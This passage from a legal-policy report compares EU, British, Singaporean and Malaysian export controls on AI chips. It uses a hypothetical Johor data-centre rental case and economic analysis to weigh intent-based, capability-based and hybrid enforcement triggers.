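EU export law starts with a capability list. Article 3 of Regulation 2021/821 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) requires an authorisation to export anything listed in Annex I. The list includes computers that exceed 70 "weighted teraflops", a measure that depends mainly on 64-bit arithmetic. A server with eight H200s appears to exceed that limit even after the formula's reductions.

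Article 4 covers goods that are not on the list. It applies to goods for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for repairing illegally exported military equipment. An exporter's duty depends on how it learned of the use:

- If the authorities have informed it that the goods "are or may be intended" for such a use, it needs an authorisation.
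- If it is itself aware that they are intended for such a use, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require one.
- If it has only grounds for suspicion, it needs an authorisation only where a member state has added that requirement to its own law.

Under Article 4, a Dutch dealer that wants to send unlisted chips to Malaysia must tell the Dutch authorities if it learns that a Chinese missile designer will use them. The article requires nothing of the dealer if the final user is training a shopping assistant.

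A Chinese military user is a harder case. The regulation counts only arms embargoes imposed by a Council decision or common position, by the UN Security Council or by the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe. EU leaders imposed the 1989 embargo on China through a political declaration, which does not obviously qualify. Article 9 lets each member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security, so a government could still put AI chips on a national list, regardless of what the buyer intends.

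Directive (EU) 2024/1226 concerns crimes against EU sanctions, which are separate from ordinary export controls. Member states had to write it into their criminal law by May 2025. Most of its offences require intent, but for trade in listed military or dual-use goods "serious negligence" is enough. A German dealer could therefore commit a crime by sending listed servers to a new company in Kazakhstan and ignoring obvious signs that they would be sent on to Moscow. An American prosecutor would have to prove the dealer acted wilfully. The directive would not help against the Beijing laboratory, because no EU sanction generally bans selling AI chips to China.

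### Britain

Britain kept the structure of the earlier EU regulation after Brexit, and the current EU rules still apply in Northern Ireland, according to the government's *NTE 2021/12* (2021). The mental state that triggers a British end-use control depends on the use, and suspicion is enough for weapons of mass destruction. The Export Control Joint Unit, which handles licences, explains in *End-use controls applying to WMD-related items, including technical help* (2022) that exporters must contact it if they know, suspect or have been informed of such a use. This control applies to British citizens anywhere in the world and covers technical help as well as goods. Violators can face up to ten years in prison.

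Controls on military uses normally apply only if the exporter is aware of the use or has a letter from the government. Britain has treated China as an embargoed destination since 2022. Its "enhanced" control lets officials require a licence for almost any goods going to the armed forces, police or intelligence services of an embargoed destination, or to anyone who obtains or develops items for them. This control applies only once officials have informed the exporter in writing, according to the unit's *Military end-use controls* (2026). Officials must also judge that the export could have a serious consequence, such as a threat to national security.

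This is almost the reverse of the American knowledge rules. A dealer in Leeds that learns the Chinese police will use its chips does not breach the enhanced control by shipping them before a letter arrives, although the guidance advises it to consult the unit and consider applying for a licence. The rule is easy for honest exporters to follow, but officials can only stop the shipments they hear about. Sanctions policy has moved the same way. *Sanctions end-use controls* tells companies to wait for a notice before applying for a licence, and bars them from exporting without a licence once they receive the notice.

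### Singapore

Singapore's law can punish exporters who had reason to suspect a weapons use and exported without a permit, and it puts part of the burden of proof on the defendant. Section 5 of the *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2002) requires a permit to export listed goods. It also requires one for any goods if an officer has notified the exporter that they are likely to be used in a nuclear, chemical, biological or related missile programme, or if the exporter knows this or has reasonable grounds to suspect it. An exporter accused of having had such grounds can avoid conviction by proving that it made all reasonable inquiries and was satisfied with the answers.

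The maximum penalty for a first offence is two years in prison and a fine of 100,000 Singapore dollars or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater. For the $30 million of chips in the Johor case, the maximum fine would be $90 million.

The Act also covers brokers, even if they never handle the goods. Section 6 applies to anyone who helps arrange a purchase or hire that they know is likely to move goods from one foreign country to another. In February the shell company's director does roughly that, because his promise to rent the cluster leads the operator to buy chips in California for delivery to Malaysia. He needs a permit if he suspects that the laboratory designs missiles. If it designs chatbots, he needs a permit only if the minister has specified such goods for the brokering rules, and even then he could register as a broker instead.

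Singapore also treats technology as transmitted once someone in Singapore makes it accessible to a person abroad. If weights count as "technology" under the Act, the shell company could commit the offence by putting a model for missile design on a Singapore server and giving Beijing the password, before anyone downloaded the file.

Singapore's export controls don't adopt the American chip rules because they follow multilateral controls, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that Singapore was instead working on a mechanism through which "America can do its own enforcement" (The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

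### Malaysia

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced that every export, transhipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips would need a permit, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). The directive the ministry issued that day is narrower. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), it requires 30 days' notice only from a person who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the chips may help a programme for weapons of mass destruction. Officials then decide whether to allow the shipment under a permit.

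If the Johor operator sells twenty servers to Shenzhen, the ministry's announcement requires a permit because of what the chips are and where they came from, whereas the directive requires nothing unless the operator has reason to suspect a weapons programme. A court would presumably apply the directive, since a press statement cannot create a crime. The servers may still need a permit if their computing speed puts them on the ordinary export-control list, so an exporter would have to check that list too.

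Malaysia's directive combines a knowledge trigger with a capability threshold. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* notes that its main chip category mirrors the American 3A090, including the total processing performance (TPP) figure of 4,800. The directive covers chips from any country, but permit applicants must attach a reexport licence from the country of origin. For American chips, Malaysia therefore relies partly on Washington's decision. The maximum prison sentence is ten years for a knowing violation and five for an unintentional one.

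These controls apply to chips leaving Malaysia. Importing chips requires no licence, and data centres need not identify their end users, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. It also reports that Nvidia limits its cloud partners' Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services. That limit is just below the 50 per cent at which BIS now claims a licence was always required.

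In November 2026 the minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced disclosure duties planned for a new law. Data centres would report their electricity consumption and the number of AI chips they import, and the ministry would also collect information about customers. The duties would cover only chips under US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), so a change in the US threshold would also change the Malaysian duty. The government expects to put a data-centre bill before Parliament in 2027. On 1 December, Johari told Parliament that officials did not know who was importing the chips and that he had asked the US government for a list (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*).

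### The regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | Mental state | Earliest stage | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Purpose, with type and quantity as a check | Intended use | Possession or development | States declare listed chemicals; an accuser must show a forbidden purpose |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No peaceful justification | Inferred from type and quantity | Development | The accuser, without an inspectorate |
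| Non-Proliferation Treaty | "Manufacture" | Purpose, on the American reading | Prototype or special components; perhaps earlier | The accuser; inspectors track nuclear material |
| Missile regime, strictest category | 500 kg over 300 km | None | Export | The exporting government assesses the system |
| Proposed AI treaty | 10²⁴ operations; 16 H100s | None | Installation of the cluster | Owners register chips and accept monitoring |
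| EU, Article 4 | Weapons or military use | Informed or aware; suspicion in some states | Before export | Officials inform, or must prove awareness |
| EU sanctions directive | Breach of a sanction | Intent; serious negligence for listed goods | Attempt | The prosecutor |
| Britain | Weapons or military use | Informed or aware; suspicion for mass-destruction weapons | Before export | Officials inform, or must prove awareness or suspicion |
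| Singapore | Listed goods, or a mass-destruction weapons use | None for a listed good's permit; otherwise notified, knowing or suspecting | Negotiation, for brokers | The accused must prove reasonable inquiries |
| Malaysia, 2025 directive | Chip specification and a mass-destruction weapons use | Knowledge or grounds to suspect | 30 days before the chips leave | The exporter gives notice; the prosecutor proves an offence |

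### The Johor case without American law

If the laboratory is training a model for a missile programme, several of these laws can apply to the people who help it. Singapore could prosecute the shell company's director for unlicensed brokering as early as February. A British engineer working on the cluster would have to report his suspicions to the British government. Malaysia could act against the operator if the servers left the country. It could perhaps also act over the September download, because its statute covers technology as well as goods. The authorities in each country would first have to learn what the model was for.

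If the model is an ordinary commercial one, these laws offer far fewer grounds for action. The chips enter Malaysia without an import licence and stay there, and renting them moves nothing across a border. The treaties do not cover the model, and the end-use controls in Europe, Britain, Singapore and Malaysia do not apply to a chatbot. Singapore could still bring a fraud case like the one against the Aperia executives if someone had lied to a supplier, but the shell company can rent the cluster without lying to anyone.

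Johari gave much the same answer about Speedmatrix, the real company in Johor. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) quotes him as saying that if a firm buys processors for its own data centre, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". His ministry later denied that it had cleared the company, and Malaysia began an investigation. After Washington blacklisted Speedmatrix, the ministry had notices sent to data-centre operators telling them not to host or serve it or the other listed firms, The Straits Times reported. The notices cover rentals without requiring proof of anyone's purpose, but they apply only to companies that the United States has already named.

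The planned disclosure duties would fill part of the gap by letting officials know that 1,000 H200s were in Johor and that a Singapore company was renting them. The electricity figures would add little, because the cluster uses only about a thousandth of the country's data-centre capacity. To stop the rental, Malaysia would need a rule on who may use the computing power, and it has not announced one. Its trade agreement with the United States has an article on aligning the two countries' export controls, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. The United States could use that article to ask for such a rule.

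## Which trigger works better: the arguments

If Malaysia restricted who may use the computing power in its data centres, it would have to choose a trigger. It could punish operators who meant to serve a forbidden customer, require a permit for every rental above a set size, or require a permit for large rentals only if the operator knew who the customer was. All three have serious defenders, though few of them were discussing rented chips.

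### Punishing the plan

The moral argument for an intent trigger is that people deserve punishment for what they choose to do. An intent rule would punish a reseller that forges the name of a parent company, but not an honest reseller whose customer lied to it. It also lets the authorities act before anyone has a working cluster. Legitimate buyers, such as a hospital that wants chips to analyse scans, would not need permission.

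The drafters of the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American state criminal laws, went furthest in this direction. According to Alonso Rimo's *Is Prevention Better than Cure?* (2021), they considered attempts and conspiracies "comparable in magnitude" to completed crimes because a person who sets out to commit one crime may well try again. On that view, Eugene Hsu, whose encryption devices never left the United States, was as dangerous as a smuggler whose shipment arrives.

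Alonso Rimo opposes most punishment of preparation, because a person who is only preparing may still give up. He also suspects that such laws punish people for being dangerous rather than for what they have done. In Spain, for example, someone who has no counterfeit money can get almost eight years in prison for owning a container designed to hide it and planning to put it into circulation. The export equivalent would be jailing someone for owning a crate with a false bottom and planning to smuggle chips in it.

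He also makes a practical objection that if preparing a crime carries the same penalty as committing it, the planner has less reason to stop. ECRA has this defect, since the maximum sentence is 20 years both for conspiring to export chips and for exporting them. A judge can give a shorter sentence to a conspirator who cancelled the order in February, but the statute does not require it. The objection is much weaker against an attempt charge in March, when the crates are already on the tarmac.

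### Controlling the item

Supporters of capability triggers include the founders of the missile regime, who restricted large rockets "regardless of purpose", and Scher and colleagues, who want to cap training runs by treaty. They mainly argue that officials can measure a rocket or a chip but cannot see what someone plans to do with it. A published threshold also gives fair notice, unlike the secret specification in *Pulungan*.

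The argument is particularly strong when a government denies its purpose. The Beijing laboratory may say that its model is for online shopping, and American officials may have no evidence to the contrary. The statement may even be true in June. If the Chinese army asks for the model a year later, the model will be just as useful to it even though nobody lied to the reseller.

Criminal lawyers have reason to be uneasy about both triggers. According to Carvalho's *Book Review* (2015), Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner's *Preventive Justice* (2014) describes eight ways in which offences can depart from the orthodox model of crime, which combines harm with culpability. An offence of planning a forbidden export requires culpability but not harm. An offence of shipping a powerful chip, whatever the shipper believed, can require neither. Ashworth and Zedner accept that the state has a duty to protect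 people, but insist that it also has a duty to respect individual rights, and they fear that this second duty is usually neglected in favour of the first.

Carvalho objects that the book applies principles of punishment to prevention and gives too little attention to what makes prevention legitimate in its own right. His objection matters here because most capability triggers in export law lead first to a licence application, and requiring an innocent company to apply for a licence needs much less justification than imprisoning its director.

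### Combining them

BIS's November rule on data centres is a hybrid that uses the threshold to select transactions and the supplier's knowledge to determine who is responsible for them.

The legal economist Steven Shavell made the economic case for combining methods in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), which compares safety regulation with liability for accidents. Regulators set imperfect standards because they lack information, while liability deters too little because some people who cause harm are never sued or cannot afford to pay. He concluded that neither method is always better and that using both is generally best.

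Another of his papers, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), lists four factors that determine the choice between the two: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. In export control, knowledge of the risk is divided. BIS can judge better than a reseller what a Chinese weapons laboratory could do with 1,000 H200s, but the reseller has met the customer and seen which bank sent the deposit. A hybrid rule uses both kinds of knowledge, because BIS sets the numerical threshold and the supplier has to act on what it knows about the buyer.

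The disadvantage is that the authorities must establish both elements, so a laboratory can escape by defeating either one. It can rent 700 chips, or rent 1,000 through a front company that fools the supplier. BIS's presumption against suppliers applies when their customers refuse to answer questions, so it doesn't help against customers who lie convincingly.

### When to intervene

*The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) sorts enforcement methods by the type of sanction, who enforces the rule and when the enforcer acts. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) develops the question of timing. The state can prevent an act, punish the act whether or not it causes harm, or punish only harm that results. Fencing off a reservoir to stop pollution is preventive, and so is a licence requirement. A fine for shipping without a licence punishes an act,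 while a fine that applied only if the laboratory's model helped to build a weapon would punish harm.

Even a rule triggered by completed capability is preventive, because a running cluster in the wrong hands is dangerous but hasn't yet hurt anyone. The dispute between intent and capability triggers is therefore about how early to act to prevent harm, and on what evidence.

Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* shows that a rule triggered by harm is cheaper to enforce because officials examine conduct only after harm has occurred. But that advantage disappears if nobody can trace the harm to its source, and investigators may never connect a missile's guidance software with a rented cluster in Johor.

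Punishing only harm also requires much larger penalties. Suppose the reseller would earn $3 million from an unlawful shipment, the authorities catch 30 per cent of offenders, and one such shipment in ten eventually causes serious harm. If the authorities punish every shipment they detect, a penalty of $10 million cancels out the expected profit. If they punish only the harmful ones, the penalty must be $100 million. The maximum civil penalty for the Johor sale is $60 million, which is enough in the first case but not in the second. A small reseller might not have even $10 million, so only prevention or the threat of prison would work.

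Garoupa and Obidzinski, in *The Scope of Punishment*, find that the two kinds of sanction deter equally well in a simple model where offenders care only about their average gain, but that the earlier sanction, for acts, punishes more people. In the reseller example, it would punish ten times as many sellers, and nine in ten of them would have caused no serious harm.

Shavell notes that safety regulators tend to concentrate on things they can check easily, such as whether a hotel has sprinklers, and leave details of behaviour to the courts. A chip's specification is similarly easy to check, because one inspection before shipment is enough. An inspector would have to watch continuously to know what a renter of the chips does with them, just as with a hotel's use of its barbecue grill.

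### What the authorities can undo

The argument for acting before completion depends on how much the authorities can recover afterwards. A cloud operator can cancel a laboratory's logins in minutes, although the laboratory keeps any model it has already copied. Chips that have arrived in Shenzhen are beyond the reach of American courts, but unlike copied weights, they wear out, and suppliers can refuse to repair or replace them.

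This is an argument against a pure completion rule, especially for weights, but it does not help in choosing between intent and an early capability trigger, because a conspiracy charge in January and a licence requirement in March both apply before the laboratory has anything.

The choice is different for stolen weights, because thieves do not apply for licences. A capability threshold is useful mainly for deciding which developers must protect their files. The withdrawn control on weights did this for companies that wanted to use its licence exception. A duty on developers would also apply before any thief had formed a plan. Even some critics of possession offences accept that the law may punish a failure to keep a dangerous object safe.

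### How often investigators can prove intent

An intent rule deters people only if investigators find the plans, and nobody knows how many they miss. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its median estimate was 140,000, which would be worth $4.2 billion at $30,000 each.

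The American cases against Hsu, the Super Micro defendants and Lui together involve about $970 million of goods, spread over more than one year. If the median estimate is right, prosecutors have found less than a quarter of one year's trade, and mostly after the goods had gone. At the bottom of the range, the entire trade would have been worth $300 million, less than the three cases combined. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to give a detection rate, but it offers little support for relying on prosecutions alone.

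Staffing also limits detection. In the same study, the think tank reported that BIS had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australia. More officers would improve enforcement of both kinds of rule. An intent rule depends more on informers, and Shavell favoured larger rewards for them.

### How many honest buyers a threshold covers

A licence requirement makes honest buyers wait. Reuters reported in August 2025 that BIS received roughly 38,000 applications in the 2023 fiscal year, took an average of 38 days to process each one, and denied about 2 per cent. It also reported that thousands of newer applications had stalled. These figures cover every kind of export, so the wait for AI chips may be quite different.

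If money tied up in a sale costs 10 per cent a year, a 38-day delay to the $30 million Johor order costs about $310,000, and a four-month delay costs $1 million. The buyer may lose more if its own customers go elsewhere.

The 2 per cent denial rate suggests that most applicants wait for a licence that BIS eventually grants. It does not show how many applicants were planning to divert goods, since BIS may refuse an honest buyer because of its country and may grant a licence to a skilled smuggler.

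The number of honest buyers affected also depends on where BIS sets the threshold. A higher threshold means fewer pointless applications, but it also lets a patient laboratory do more without applying for a license.

### Working around the line

Critics of thresholds point out that once a number is published, people know exactly how to stay below it, as Nvidia did with the A800. Intent rules have the same weakness, though it is less obvious. The parties can put nothing in writing, give the paperwork to an employee who doesn't know the plan, or postpone the decision until the goods are abroad, a delay that would have cleared the defendant in *Quincy*.

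A buyer who stays under a well-placed threshold usually gives up some capability. A laboratory that rents 700 chips instead of 1,000 has 30 per cent less computing power, which is partly what BIS wanted. Under an intent trigger, the same laboratory could get all 1,000 by successfully hiding its intentions. Thresholds work less well when the buyer can split an acquisition into pieces and combine them later.

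An intent rule can help close that gap. If the laboratory splits its order between two operators and secretly runs the machines as one cluster, ECRA's ban on acting with intent to evade might apply even if neither operator knew. The ban should not apply to a company that really manages with 700 chips.

### A break-even calculation

The following calculation is this report's own, and its inputs are illustrative. It compares requiring a licence for every transfer with relying only on investigations into intent. Let *p* be the share of buyers who plan to divert the chips. Licensing stops a fraction *e* of them and intent-based enforcement stops a fraction *d*. Licensing costs *c* for each lawful transfer, and each diversion that succeeds does harm *H*. The capability rule is worth its cost if:

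p(e − d)H > (1 − p)c

Suppose *p* is 0.02, *e* is 0.8, *d* is 0.3 and *c* is $1 million, roughly the cost of the four-month delay. Of 1,000 transfers, 20 are planned diversions. Licensing stops 16 of them and investigations stop 6, so licensing prevents 10 more. It also costs the 980 honest buyers and their suppliers $980 million. Each extra diversion prevented therefore costs $98 million, and the licence requirement is worthwhile only if a diversion does more harm than that. For comparison, the chips themselves cost $30 million.

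The break-even harm is very sensitive to the share of diverters. It rises to $998 million if the share is 0.2 per cent instead of 2 per cent, and falls to $8 million if the share is 20 per cent. This favours strict licensing for destinations where diversion is common and lighter rules elsewhere, provided officials can tell these destinations apart.

The share also depends on what the law forbids. If every Chinese tenant in Malaysia counts as a diverter, *p* is very high and licensing looks easy to justify. But many of those tenants may be running shopping sites, so the average harm would be much lower. A government could not fairly combine the high share from a broad definition with the high harm from a narrow one.

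A hybrid rule can do better than either trigger alone. Suppose suppliers know enough about their customers to exempt nine in ten honest buyers from licensing, while licensing still stops 70 per cent of diverters. The cost falls to $98 million, and the rule prevents eight more diversions than investigations alone. If each diversion would have done $200 million of harm, the net benefit is about $1.5 billion, against $1.02 billion for universal licensing. If diverters learn to pass as exempt customers and licensing stops only 40 per cent of them, the net benefit drops to about $300 million. The hybrid is then worse than universal licensing, so its value depends on how well suppliers can recognise a front company.

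The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- Licensing and investigation are not really alternatives. A false licence application is evidence of intent, so a licence requirement can raise *d* as well.
- Some smugglers never try because they fear prison, and the model counts them only if *d* includes deterrence.
- A laboratory that fails to get American chips may buy Chinese ones, which reduces the harm that stopping it prevents.
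- The diverters who escape may be the most dangerous, since a military programme can afford a better disguise than a small trader.
- The calculation omits the government's own costs and treats a delay as the only burden on honest buyers. It puts no price on convicting an innocent person.

*H* is the least certain input. It would have to include a small chance of an enormous harm, such as a decisive military advantage, and officials have no record of similar events to estimate it from. The formula is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for settling the argument.

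### Different triggers for different sanctions

Much of the disagreement disappears if different sanctions can have different triggers. A mistaken conviction can imprison someone for years, which is a much greater harm than the delay a mistaken licence requirement causes a company. The table sets out this report's own proposal, in which the authorities need better evidence of fault to impose more severe consequences.

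| Measure | Proposed trigger | In the Johor case |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The chip's capability and destination, whatever anyone intends | The reseller applies before the March shipment |
| Seizure | Reasonable grounds to believe that someone plans an unlawful transfer | Officers hold the crates while they check a false end user |
| Civil penalty | No fault needed for facts a supplier can easily check; reason to know for facts the customer can hide | The reseller pays for ignoring the delivery country, but not for a disguise that would have fooled any careful seller |
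| Prison | Knowledge of the facts and of the conduct's illegality | The director goes to prison if he set up the shell company as a disguise |

American law already follows part of this pattern. Licences depend on chip specifications, and only wilful violations can lead to prison. Keeping some measures out of the criminal courts also answers one of the worries examined in *Inchoate criminality*, that the state would do better to pursue prevention outside criminal law.

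Seizure needs a lower standard of proof than conviction because officials must decide quickly, and they can return the goods if they are wrong. To give officials more reason to hurry, the law should let owners claim damages when a groundless seizure loses them a sale, as the Foreign Enlistment Act 1870 did for shipowners.

The civil rule would be narrower than the strict liability in *Iran Air*. Strict liability makes sense for a chip's model number or the country on the delivery address, because a supplier can look these up and a lawsuit about its state of mind would waste time. It makes less sense for a customer's hidden owner, because punishing a supplier that made every sensible check gives it no reason to check more carefully and may lead it to stop selling to small foreign companies.

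The best argument against this distinction is that suppliers would dispute which facts they could easily have checked, and BIS has few people to fight such cases. Published instructions on whom to ask and which records to keep would reduce those disputes, much as the safe harbour BIS proposed in 2004 would have done.

Shavell would use fines before prison because a fine only transfers money, while imprisonment uses up resources. That order suits a large chip supplier, which can pay a fine. It works badly for a shell company with no money, whose director may have planned the whole scheme. Prison is then the only sanction likely to deter him, if a court can ever reach him.

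The law could also give planners a reason to stop by lowering the maximum sentence for conspirators who cancel the shipment and report the plan before any chips leave. This would answer part of Alonso Rimo's criticism and give investigators the messages and names they find hardest to get. BIS already reduces civil penalties for companies that report their own violations, but conspirators have no comparable assurance, because they face up to 20 years in prison whether or not they cancel and report the plan.
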